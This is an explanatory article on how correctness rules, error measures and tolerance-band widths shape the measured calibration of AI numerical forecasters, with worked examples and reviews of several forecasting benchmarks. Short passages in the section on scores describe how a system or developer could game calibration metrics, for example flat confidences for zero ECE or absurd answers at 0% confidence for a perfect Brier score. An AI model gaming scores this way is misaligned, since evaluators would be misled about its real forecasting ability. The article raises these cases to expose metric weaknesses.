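# How tolerance bands and correctness thresholds shape the measured calibration of AI forecasts

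## What happens between a numerical forecast and a calibration score

An AI forecasting system is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that answers questions about things nobody knows yet, such as whether a bill will pass or what a barrel of oil will cost in March. Many of these systems attach a probability to each answer. A system is well calibrated when these probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability are correct. This matters because people act on the probabilities, and if answers given a 90% probability are right only 60% of the time, someone who relies on them will take risks they would otherwise have declined.

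A forecast that a bill will pass is easy to check, because the bill either passes or it doesn't. To check a forecast of the price of oil, somebody first has to decide how close it must be to count as right. The calibration score depends on that decision as well as on the forecaster.

### How good AI forecasters are, and at what

On the questions researchers usually put to them, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI programs ("bots") and ten professional human forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. When a question resolves Yes, a team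 that forecast 80% scores about 13 points more than a team that forecast 70%. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists several systems as statistically level with a human baseline from 2024. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the top systems may be repackaging prediction-market prices.

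Most of these questions have discrete answers. In ForecastBench, as Epoch AI describes it, systems assign probabilities to events; in July the Forecasting Research Institute was still planning to add questions about quantiles of a quantity in fall 2026. FutureEval is more mixed. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 56% of the preceding season's questions were yes-or-no, 13% were multiple-choice and 31% were numeric, but professionals and bots were compared on only 27 numeric questions out of 99. The bots were ahead on those by 3.47 points and behind on the other two types, though Metaculus warns against relying much on such small samples. The parity between bots and professionals is therefore mostly on questions about events. It is also parity in accuracy, which a system can achieve even if its probabilities for quantities are badly off. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko,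 2026) fills this gap with a benchmark of 1,000 purely numerical questions, on which none of the eleven models tested produced 90% ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time.

### One forecast, followed through

One question in QuantSightBench is how large the annual silver supply deficit (the amount by which demand exceeds supply) will be in 2025, in million ounces. Suppose a system answers 105 with 70% confidence; both numbers are invented. The true value is 117.6.

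The forecast of 105 million ounces is too low by 12.6 million, or 10.7% of the true value. The evaluator needs a *correctness rule*, which labels a forecast "right" or "wrong" given the true value, because the question, the answer and the outcome don't determine whether an error of that size is acceptable. For a single number, the rule is often a *tolerance band*, a range around the true value within which the forecast counts as right. The forecast of 105 million is wrong under a 5% band, which runs from 111.7 to 123.5 million, but right under a 20% band, which runs from 94.1 to 141.1 million.

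The evaluator records the 0 or 1 next to the *stated confidence*, the 70%, and does the same for a few hundred other questions. The average of these marks is the *hit rate*. To get a calibration score, the evaluator compares hit rates with stated confidences among forecasts of similar confidence. The score doesn't depend on the size of each miss, so under the 5% band, forecasts of 105 ounces and 5 ounces both get a 0.

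### Why a quantity needs a rule and an event does not

Compare a typical yes-or-no question from Metaculus: will OpenAI file an initial registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026? The author of the question has already written down what will count as Yes. A 70% from the forecaster can only be the probability of that event, and the evaluator checks that same event. (Some yes-or-no questions begin as quantities, as in "Will the silver deficit exceed 100 million ounces?", but there the author makes the cut before anyone forecasts.)

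Exact equality between forecast and truth is a poor correctness rule for a continuous quantity. The quantity has next to no chance of landing on any particular number, so an honest confidence in an exact hit would be close to zero for good and bad forecasters alike. The figure 117.6 is also rounded, and could stand for anything from 117.55 to 117.65. An "exact" match is therefore a tolerance band too, about 0.04% on either side, and whoever rounded the figure set its width.

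The trouble goes deeper than strictness, because the band also fixes what the 70% is a probability *of*. Write *y* for the true value. A forecast of 105 is within 5% of *y* when

$$|105 - y| \le 0.05\,y, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{105}{1.05} \le y \le \frac{105}{0.95}.$$

Under the 5% band, "105, with 70% confidence" means a 70% chance that the deficit lies between 100 and 110.5. Under the 20% band, it means a 70% chance that the deficit lies between 87.5 and 131.25. Since the wide range contains the narrow one, a coherent forecaster could give both 70% only by assigning no probability to the values in the wide range that fall outside the narrow one. If the prompt doesn't specify a band, the system's answer could mean either, and an evaluator who chooses a band afterwards is also deciding which claim to score.

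The rough everyday meaning of "right" for a quantity depends on the subject. A 5% error is large for a country's population but tiny for the cost of a war. Perhaps a capable system should know this everyday meaning, but a poor score might show only that the system and the evaluator had different conventions in mind.

### Four forms of answer

The system's output affects how much of this the evaluator has to decide. The table continues the silver example, again with invented forecasts.

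| Form of answer | Example | Correctness rule | Mark, given a truth of 117.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with stated confidence | 105, 70% | Forecast lies within a tolerance band | Wrong within 5%, right within 20% |
| Interval | 90% interval from 82 to 135 | Interval contains the truth | Right |
| Set of quantiles | 5%: 82; 25%: 96; 50%: 105; 75%: 116; 95%: 135 | Truth lies at or below each quantile | Yes for the 95% quantile, no for the rest |
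| Full distribution | A probability for every possible range | Any of the rules above | Depends on the rule |

With an interval forecast, the evaluator fixes a probability in advance, the *nominal level* (here 90%), and the system supplies the width. The rule for correctness has nothing to adjust, because the interval either contains the true value, 117.6, or doesn't. The share of intervals that contain the true value is their *coverage*. A well-calibrated system's 90% intervals have coverage near 90%.

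A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall at or below with a given probability. Each one works like a yes-or-no question whose probability the evaluator has set. Over many questions, the outcome should fall at or below the 25% quantile a quarter of the time. A single result, such as the silver deficit, can't show whether that holds, so an outcome above four of the five quantiles doesn't by itself mean the forecast was bad.

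A full distribution, which Metaculus collects for numeric questions, contains the information in the other forms. An evaluator can use it to calculate an interval at any level, or the probability that the deficit lies between 100 and 110.5, or between 87.5 and 131.25. Choosing a band afterward doesn't change what the forecast means, because the system has already given a probability for each range.

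The usual scores depend on the type of forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, pairs event probabilities with the Brier score or a logarithmic score, quantiles with pinball loss (an error measure that weights overshooting and undershooting according to the quantile), and distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Point forecasts get measures of average error, such as the mean absolute error, which don't involve confidence or classify forecasts as right or wrong. Evaluators use a tolerance band when a point forecast comes with a confidence and they need to check that confidence.

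### From marks to scores

Put exactly, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *p*, the answers to which it gives confidence *p* are right a share *p* of the time. Real data never contain enough forecasts at every *p*, so evaluators sort the forecasts into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|h_b - c_b\bigr|$$

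Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *h_b* the hit rate in that bin and *c_b* the average stated confidence in it. An ECE of zero is a perfect score. When a tolerance band determines which forecasts count as correct, the result is a *tolerance-based ECE*.

The example below uses five invented forecasts, few enough to do the calculation by hand. Four of the questions are real, from QuantSightBench and FutureEval, and the fifth is made up.

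| Quantity | Truth | Forecast | Confidence | Error | Within 5% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver deficit, 2025 (million ounces) | 117.6 | 105 | 70% | 10.7% | Wrong | Right |
| US gasoline price, April 2026 ($ per gallon) | 4.103 | 3.50 | 70% | 14.7% | Wrong | Right |
| Made-up quantity | 80 | 104 | 70% | 30.0% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yearly climate finance pledged by 2035 ($ billion) | 300 | 300 | 90% | 0% | Right | Right |
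| Confirmed deaths in the Air India AI 171 crash | 260 | 241 | 90% | 7.3% | Wrong | Right |

Under the 20% band, two of the three forecasts at 70% are right, a hit rate of 66.7% and a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Both forecasts at 90% are right, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is (3/5 × 0.033) + (2/5 × 0.10) = 0.06, so the system looks well calibrated. When the 5% band is applied to the same forecasts and outcomes, none of the three forecasts at 70% is right and one of the two at 90% is, so the ECE is (3/5 × 0.70) + (2/5 × 0.40) = 0.58 and the system looks badly calibrated.

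Five forecasts are too few to estimate ECE reliably. With three in a bin, the hit rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster at 70% will show a gap of at least 3.3 percentage points. Larger samples shrink this effect, but an ECE computed from bins with few forecasts tends to make a calibrated forecaster look worse than it is.

The ECE also doesn't measure whether the confidences separate answers that deserve more trust from those that deserve less, and more data won't fix this. Suppose the system had given 80% confidence to all five answers. Four of the five are right under the 20% band, so the single bin has a hit rate of exactly 80% and the ECE falls to zero, even though the confidences have become less useful. A developer who knows a system's usual hit rate could get this result on purpose by giving every answer that confidence.

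The flat 80% lacks *sharpness*, which is how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. Confidences are sharp when they are near 0% or 100%, and not when they all sit at the average. Narrower intervals are sharper. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model that always gives an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage but is useless. Xu and colleagues follow earlier statistical work in aiming for forecast distributions that are as sharp as possible while still calibrated.

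The *Brier score* picks up both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the mark, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. Under the 20% band, the two correct forecasts at 70% contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each, the wrong one contributes 0.49, and the two at 90% contribute 0.01 each, for an average of 0.138. The flat 80% comes out at 0.16. So the original confidences win on the Brier score, although they lose on the ECE. (Under the 5% band they score 0.458, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.)

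The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the answer is right with probability *p* and reports *q*, the score it expects is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when *q* = *p*. Reporting a higher or lower confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

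This guarantee covers only the confidence. It takes the correctness rule and the answer as fixed, but a system that knows the rule can choose its answer to improve its score. An honest report has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is close to 0 or 1. A system that answered the silver question with 5 million ounces and 0% confidence would therefore almost certainly get a perfect Brier score, even though its forecast would be useless. Reporting the hit rate beside the Brier score exposes that trick, but the hit rate also rewards choosing the number most likely to fall within the band, which need not be the forecaster's median, mean or single most likely value.

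## Absolute, relative and log-ratio error, and the answers each one rewards

The number most likely to fall within a tolerance band depends on whether the band is set by absolute, relative or log-ratio error. "Within 5%" and "within a factor of 1.05" accept nearly the same forecasts, but "within 50%" and "within a factor of 1.5" accept different ranges. A forecaster who knows which of these applies can score better by changing the answer, without learning anything new about the quantity being forecast.

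### Five units of error

Here *x* is the forecast and *y* is the true value. The last column of the table lists the forecasts that each band accepts when *y* is 100.

| Unit of error | Formula | Example of a band | Forecasts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $\lvert x-y\rvert$ | Within 50 units | 50 to 150 |
| Relative to the truth | $\lvert x-y\rvert / y$ | Within 50% | 50 to 150 |
| Relative to the forecast | $\lvert x-y\rvert / x$ | Within 50% | 66.7 to 200 |
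| Log-ratio | $\lvert \ln(x/y)\rvert$ | Within a factor of 1.5 | 66.7 to 150 |
| Scaled by recent volatility | $\lvert x-y\rvert / s$ | Within 3*s*, where *s* = 5 | 85 to 115 |

In the last row, *s* is the standard deviation of the quantity's recent values, a measure of how much it has been moving about.

If the truth is 100, error relative to the truth rates forecasts of 50 and 150 as equally bad, although 50 is off by a factor of 2 and 150 only by a factor of 1.5. This leniency towards low forecasts grows with the band. A 100% band runs from 0 to 200, so a forecast of zero passes, as it would for any positive truth. Error relative to the forecast favours high forecasts instead, and its 100% band accepts any forecast of 50 or more. Only a log-ratio band allows the same factor of error in both directions. With a factor of 2, it accepts forecasts from 50 to 200.

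These differences are very small for narrow bands. If the true value is 100, a 5% band relative to the truth accepts forecasts from 95 to 105, a 5% band relative to the forecast accepts 95.2 to 105.3, and a factor of 1.05 accepts 95.2 to 105. An evaluator who scores day-ahead forecasts of stock prices can use any of them. The choice matters a good deal when forecasts routinely miss by half or more. The term "relative error" is also ambiguous, because some statisticians reserve it for error relative to the forecast, while software engineers use it for error relative to the truth.

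### Zeros, negative values, percentages and dates

Relative error is undefined when the true value is zero, because the formula divides by zero, and a 5% band shrinks to a single point. Near zero, small misses produce large relative errors. If an economy grows by 0.1% and the forecast was 0.3%, the relative error is 200%, though few economists would call it a bad forecast. Dividing by the absolute value of *y* handles negative true values but not zero. Log-ratio error requires both the forecast and the true value to be above zero. It has no similar fix for negative values, because no positive multiple of a loss of 1 million equals a profit of 1 million.

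Percentages cause a different problem, because their relative error depends on how the question is phrased. Suppose a forecaster expects 96% of parcels to arrive and 98% do. The error relative to the truth is about 2%. If the question is about lost parcels instead, the same forecast is 4% against an actual 2%, and the relative error is 100%. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the error in percentage points or by comparing odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). With either phrasing, the forecast is then off by 2 percentage points, or by a factor of about 2 in the odds.

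Relative error depends on where a scale puts its zero, and that choice is arbitrary for calendar years and for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A 5% band around the year 2030 extends about a century in each direction. A temperature of 10°C is also 50°F or 283 kelvins, and "within 5%" allows an error of 0.5°C if the temperature is expressed in Celsius, 1.4°C if in Fahrenheit and 14°C if in kelvins. For dates, the evaluator can instead count days from the forecast, but then the band for an event one day away extends little more than an hour in each direction.

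Absolute error avoids these problems, but a tolerance that suits one question may not suit another. A tolerance of 5 is about 4% of the 2025 silver deficit in million ounces, but more than the price of a gallon of gasoline in dollars. Dividing the error by recent volatility makes such questions comparable, and the result doesn't depend on the units or the zero point. However, this requires past values, which a one-off quantity such as the death toll of an accident doesn't have. And if a series hasn't moved, as when a central bank holds its interest rate for a year, *s* is zero.

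### The best answer under each criterion

Suppose a forecaster's belief about a positive quantity is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Let *m* be the median and let the bell curve have a standard deviation of 1, so that the forecaster gives about 68% probability to the range from *m*/2.72 to 2.72*m*. That is a wide belief, but not an absurd one about the cost of a war. The density is

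$$f(y) \propto \frac{1}{y}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln y-\ln m)^2\right).$$

Under a very narrow absolute band, the chance of a hit is roughly the band's width times the density at *x*, so the best answer is the mode, where the density peaks. Setting the derivative of ln *f* to zero gives ln *y* = ln *m* − 1, so the forecaster should report *m*/*e*, or about 0.37*m*.

The average error relative to the truth, which forecasters call the mean absolute percentage error or MAPE, leads to the same number by another route. Its expected value is

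$$\int \frac{|x-y|}{y}\,f(y)\,dy,$$

which is the ordinary absolute error under a reweighted belief, with density proportional to *f*(*y*)/*y*. The median minimises absolute error, so the best answer is the median of the reweighted belief. Dividing by *y* moves the bell curve for ln *y* down by 1, and its median falls to 0.37*m*. For error relative to the forecast, a similar calculation weights the belief by *y* instead. The curve moves up by 1 and the best answer is *em*, about 2.72*m*.

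A log-ratio band has the same width on the logarithmic scale wherever it is centred. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the forecaster does best by centring the band on the curve's peak, which means reporting *m* whether the band is a factor of 1.1 or a factor of 10. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, which for this belief is *m* times the square root of *e*, or about 1.65*m*.

| Criterion | Best answer in general | Log standard deviation 1 | Log standard deviation 0.2 |
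|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow absolute band | Mode | 0.37*m* | 0.96*m* |
| Mean error relative to the truth (MAPE) | Median after weighting by 1/*y* | 0.37*m* | 0.96*m* |
| Mean absolute error | Median | *m* | *m* |
| Log-ratio band | Midpoint of the likeliest band on the log scale | *m* | *m* |
| Mean squared error | Mean | 1.65*m* | 1.02*m* |
| Mean error relative to the forecast | Median after weighting by *y* | 2.72*m* | 1.04*m* |

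The best answers differ by a factor of more than seven for the wide belief and by about 8% for the narrow one. The choice of error measure therefore matters most on questions where the forecaster is most uncertain.

A *band* drawn in percent doesn't reward the same answer as an *average* error in percent. With a band of a fraction *ε* of the truth, a forecast *x* is right when *y* lies between *x*/(1 + *ε*) and *x*/(1 − *ε*). On the log scale this is again a fixed width, and centring it on the bell curve gives

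$$x = m\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

The best answer is 0.999*m* for a 5% band and 0.87*m* for a 50% band. A forecaster who answers 63% below the median to minimize MAPE will score fewer hits with either band.

Absolute bands behave less simply as they widen. The best position is the one where the density is equal at both ends of the band, because otherwise a small shift would gain more probability than it lost. For a band of *c* on either side, this works out to

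$$x=\sqrt{c^2+(0.37m)^2}.$$

When *c* is half the median *m*, the best answer is 0.62*m*, which has a 53% chance of a hit, compared with 41% for honestly reporting the median. When *c* equals the median, the best answer rises to 1.07*m*.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) generalize these cases in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. A hit-or-miss score with a fixed absolute band rewards the midpoint of the *modal interval*, the range most likely to contain the outcome among all ranges as wide as the band. A score is *consistent* for a feature of a belief if reporting that feature always gives the best expected score, much as a proper scoring rule does for a probability. The paper also proves that hit-or-miss is essentially the only score consistent for the midpoint of the modal interval, whereas many scores are consistent for the mean or the median. An evaluator who gives partial credit to near misses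 therefore changes which answer is best.

An evaluator also can't get forecasters to report the mode by shrinking the band to zero width, because then every forecast misses. Brehmer and Gneiting cite a proof that no other score gets them to report it either, for broad families of continuous beliefs.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), which derives the weighted medians above, uses a simulation to show how much damage a mismatch can do. Four forecasters each predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and reports its true mean each day. The "optimist" always answers 5, and the "pessimist" always answers 0.05. The fourth forecaster also knows the process but gives the best answer for whichever error measure applies. Lower scores are better.

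| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the truth | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best answer for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician, who has all the available information, scores worse than a constant forecast on three of the four measures. Errors relative to the truth become enormous on days when the price is almost zero, and the fourth forecaster avoids them by answering 0.0000000001 every time. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents reported using error relative to the truth as a measure.

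The paper recommends either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking for a particular feature of their belief, such as the median, and scoring it with a measure that is consistent for that feature. Asking for "a forecast" and picking an error measure later does neither. The advice applies to language models too. A model that has learned to report something like a median will look worse under MAPE than one that habitually guesses low, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the second model has better information.

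### Software costs and air pollution

Software engineers and air-quality modellers were scoring numerical predictions with bands and relative errors long before anyone tested language models. In software cost estimation, the two usual measures were the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), another name for MAPE, and a hit rate called PRED(25), the share of estimates within 25% of the actual cost.

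MMRE and PRED(25) can rank two estimators in opposite orders. If project costs scatter around their medians with the wide lognormal spread used above, an estimator who reports the median each time has an MMRE of 113% and a PRED(25) of 20%. A colleague who reports 37% of the median has a much better MMRE, 68%, but a worse PRED(25), 13%. A manager who picked the colleague based on MMRE would get estimates that five projects in six will overrun.

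In *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003) found that MMRE doesn't always select the best model. In their 2002 working paper, they had said without qualification that MMRE doesn't select the best model, and concluded that 15 to 25 years of results on software prediction models were unreliable. The later wording is safer, because MMRE can still rank two models correctly when errors are small or when both models tend to err in the same direction.

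PRED(25) doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so an estimator who is always 20% too low and one who is always 20% too high both score 100%. In *What accuracy statistics really measure*, Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) explained this using the ratio *z* = estimate/actual. MMRE measures the spread of *z*, and PRED(25) measures its kurtosis, roughly how far its values pile up in a central peak with long tails. Neither shows where the centre of *z* lies or whether its distribution is skewed. They recommended reporting those as well, for instance with a box plot of *z*. The data needed to compute an AI forecaster's hit rate are also enough to compute the median of forecast/truth, and a median of 0.6 would show a tendency to forecast too low that the hit rate doesn't show.

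Air-quality modellers define the tolerance band as a ratio. A predicted pollutant concentration counts as right if it is between half and twice the measured one, and the share of predictions that meet this test is called FAC2, for "factor of two". In a 2004 review of the field's evaluation measures, Chang and Hanna considered FAC2 the most robust because very high and very low values have little influence on it. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 counts as one miss under FAC2 but can dominate an average error.

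Henderson, Jones and Stare (2001), cited by Gneiting, proposed the same rule for survival times. They argued that most people would accept a predicted lifetime of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months. Under this rule, the best answer is the midpoint, on the log scale, of the most likely band. For a lognormal belief, this is the median. A factor band is therefore a sensible default for positive quantities of uncertain size, because a forecaster who reports the median has little to gain from adjusting the answer to suit the scoring rule. But if the belief is lopsided or has two peaks on the log scale, the best answer moves away from the median.

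### The rules of four AI benchmarks

The four recent benchmarks below ask AI systems for numbers, and each handles the choice of unit differently. They score only the number, without a stated confidence. To measure calibration on their questions, an evaluator would have to add confidences and convert any partial credit to right or wrong.

The most elaborate band belongs to TerraBench, a set of 403 tasks in which agents answer questions about weather, crops, floods and the like by running scientific software. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, compute a tolerance for each number from three ingredients:

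$$\lambda = \max(\tau_{\text{abs}},\ \tau_{\text{rel}}\,|y|,\ f).$$

Here *τ*_abs is an absolute tolerance, *τ*_rel a relative one and *f* a minimum, or "floor". With invented settings of 2 units, 5% and 1 unit, a truth of 100 has a tolerance of 5, from the relative part. A truth of 10 would get only 0.5 from that part, so the absolute tolerance of 2 takes over, and it still applies at a truth of zero or below. Taking the maximum thus repairs the failure of relative error near zero. (Since *τ*_abs and *f* are both constants for a given number, only the larger of them ever has an effect.)

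TerraBench then reports two scores. Hit@tol gives 1 for an error of at most *λ* and 0 otherwise. NumScore also gives 1 inside the band, but outside it the score halves with every further *λ* of error, so errors of 2*λ*, 3*λ* and 4*λ* score 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A missing number scores 0. The best model in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a Hit@tol of 22.9 and a NumScore of 28.4, out of 100, so its misses got about 7% credit on average. An error of up to 2*λ* gets at least half credit, so at most about one miss in seven was that close, and doubling the band would still have left most of the misses outside it.

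The halving generally changes the best answer, as Brehmer and Gneiting's result implies. For the wide lognormal belief and an absolute tolerance of half the median, the best answer is 0.62*m* under Hit@tol and about 0.85*m* under NumScore. This difference would matter more for a forecast than for a task with a computable answer, where a competent agent should have little uncertainty left.

FutureWorld does score forecasts. It is an environment for training and testing agents on questions that resolve within days, such as the price of a certain type of hog in yuan per kilogram on April 29, 2026. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, take eight consecutive values of the quantity, the last of which is the true value *v* on the target date, and calculate their standard deviation *σ*. A forecast $\hat v$ then scores

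$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\left(\frac{\hat v-v}{3\sigma}\right)^{2}\right),$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An error of one standard deviation scores 0.89, two score 0.56 and three score nothing. The rule allows more room for prices that swing than for prices that barely move, which is what a fixed percentage can't do.

Including the true value among the eight means that a surprise widens the scale on which the evaluator judges the forecast. Suppose the hog price stood at 10 yuan for seven readings and then jumped to 12. The standard deviation of all eight values is 0.71, and a forecast of "no change" scores 0.11. The same forecast would score 0.11 if the price had jumped to 20, because the error and the standard deviation grow in proportion. Without the true value, the seven flat readings would have a standard deviation of zero, and the forecast would score 0 in either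 case.

The same feature gives a forecaster who wants a high score a reason to lean towards the recent average. Outcomes far from recent values have a larger *σ*, so errors on them lose fewer points. The prompt that Han and colleagues print contains only a request for "a numeric prediction" and no description of the score, the practice that Gneiting warned against. Over four days, six leading agents averaged between 5.2 (GPT-5.4) and 18.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) out of 100 on the numeric questions. There were at most 20 such questions a day, so those averages are based on few forecasts.

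CryptoBench, a monthly set of 50 questions about cryptocurrency markets, accepts answers within 5% of the true value for any number that moves with the market. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) justify this band by the delay in fetching data, since an agent shouldn't lose credit for looking up a price a few minutes before or after the reference answer. That is a good reason for lookup questions, but some of the questions ask for predictions, and the paper makes no separate allowance for them. For a forecast, the 5% band sets how much foresight the agent needs, which depends on how far the market moves before the answer comes in.

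Another language model grades each response from 0 to 3, giving 3 to an answer whose numbers are all within tolerance and 2 to one with "minor inaccuracies", so a near miss may still score 2 if the grader judges the error minor. When prompted directly, GPT-5 scored 58.8% on simple retrieval questions and 6.3% on simple prediction questions. Guo and colleagues read gaps like this as a weakness in predictive reasoning. Some of the gap may come from holding forecasts to a standard designed for look-ups, although not all the prediction questions ask for a number.

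*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate tolerance for each number instead of a general formula. Agents try to reproduce the results of 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks, and the papers' own authors supply the tolerances. Each tolerance is meant to cover the variation between correct implementations, which may draw different random samples or round differently. No single absolute tolerance could suit every answer, because one is a count of 864,268 stars and another is a median force error of 0.000011. A single percentage would fit badly too, because two correct programs should agree exactly on the number of rows in a table but may differ on an estimate from random samples.

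An agent gets credit for a task only if every number in its answer is within tolerance, and this rule can matter more than the width of any one band. One task asks for the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, each with a median and the two ends of a 90% range, which makes nine numbers. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each number right, independently of the others, it would complete the task 39% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because the numbers in such a task come from one analysis and tend to be right or wrong together. Still, an agent that attached 90% confidence to each number could be perfectly calibrated on the individual numbers and look badly overconfident if an evaluator compared that 90% with the share of tasks it completed.

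## How the width of the band decides whether a forecaster looks overconfident

After choosing a unit of error, an evaluator must also choose how wide to make the band, and that choice alone can make the same forecasts look badly overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a forecaster answers several hundred questions about positive quantities, stating 70% confidence each time, and the evaluator then widens the band while keeping the answers, confidences and outcomes fixed.

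### The hit-rate curve

Let *e* = ln(*x*/*y*) be the signed log error of a forecast *x* when the truth is *y*, so that a positive *e* means the forecast was too high. Assume these errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. A forecast is within a factor *k* of the truth when *e* lies between −ln *k* and ln *k*, so the hit rate is

$$h(k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln k}{s}\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{s}\right)-1,$$

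where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The table uses *s* = 0.5, which puts about two forecasts in three within a factor of 1.65.

| Band | Hit rate | Stated confidence minus hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.1 | 15% | +55 points |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 34% | +36 points |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 58% | +12 points |
| Within a factor of 1.68 | 70% | 0 |
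| Within a factor of 2 | 83% | −13 points |
| Within a factor of 3 | 97% | −27 points |

Setting *h*(*k*) equal to the stated confidence *c* gives the width at which the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated:

$$k^{*}=\exp\!\left(s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\right).$$

For *c* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.5, this is 1.68. The curve is steep there, so an evaluator who uses 1.85 instead adds about eight percentage points to the hit rate. Few evaluators could justify choosing 1.68 over 1.85.

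The hit rate depends only on the ratio of ln *k* to *s*, so a more accurate forecaster reaches 70% with a narrower band. The required *k* is 1.23 when *s* = 0.2 and 2.82 when *s* = 1.

The bell curve is a convenient assumption. Whatever the shape of the errors, a wider band accepts everything a narrower one does, so widening the band can't lower the hit rate. If the errors followed a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, with the same crossing at 1.68, the hit rate would be 20% instead of 15% within a factor of 1.1, and 80% instead of 83% within a factor of 2.

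Because this forecaster always says 70%, all its answers fall into a single bin and the ECE is the size of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The ECE is 0.12 for a factor of 1.5 and 0.13 for a factor of 2, but the forecaster is overconfident with the narrower band and underconfident with the wider one. The same thing happens in real data for other reasons. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a model trained on clean labels with one trained on labels that were 10% randomly corrupted. The ECE is 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with corrupted ones, but average confidence is 6.6 points above accuracy for the first model and 4.6 points below it for the second.

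*V-ECE* (2026) proposes splitting the calibration error for yes-or-no predictions into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. With a tolerance band, an evaluator can get most of the benefit by reporting the average stated confidence and the hit rate next to the ECE.

### Forecasts that lean one way

Many forecasters are systematically too high or too low. If the signed log errors have mean *b* instead of 0, the hit rate becomes

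$$h(k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln k-b}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln k-b}{s}\right).$$

Suppose the typical forecast is 50% too high, so *b* = ln 1.5, and *s* is still 0.5. The hit rates within factors of 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 fall to 11%, 25%, 45% and 70%, and the crossing moves from 1.68 to almost exactly 2. An evaluator who uses a factor of 2 would report near-perfect calibration for this forecaster and 13 points of underconfidence for the one with no bias.

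Language models can have much larger biases than this. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing or debugging code, and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.11 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.60 times for GPT-4o. Half of GPT-5's estimates were too high by a factor of 6.11 or more, so at least half of them fall outside any narrower band. The prompt did not ask for confidence levels, but if GPT-5 had stated 70% confidence in each estimate, it would have looked overconfident by at least 20 points with a band of a factor of 2, 3 or 5.

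Dividing every estimate by 6.11 would remove this bias without any new information about the tasks. It wouldn't reduce the scatter around the median, which reflects how well the model's estimates distinguish long tasks from short ones. The hit rate doesn't separate the bias from the scatter, which is another reason to report the median of forecast/truth beside it.

### Confidence with and without a named band

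Whether the gap counts against the forecaster depends on what the evaluator asked. If the prompt was "How likely is it that your forecast is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value?" and the system's answer was 70%, then a hit rate of 34% means the system was overconfident by 36 percentage points. Scoring the same forecasts within a factor of 2 would not test that answer, because the 70% applied only to the narrower band.

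*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) showed five models a photograph and asked whether it was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and how confident they were from 0 to 1. When the models wrongly said yes, they gave a confidence of 0.8 or more 83.8% of the time. Because the question stated the tolerance, a looser idea of "near" can't explain those confidences. But the 83.8% isn't a calibration score. A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is calibrated, even though all its mistakes carry high confidence. Measuring the models' miscalibration also requires the share of all answers given at 0.8 or above that were right.

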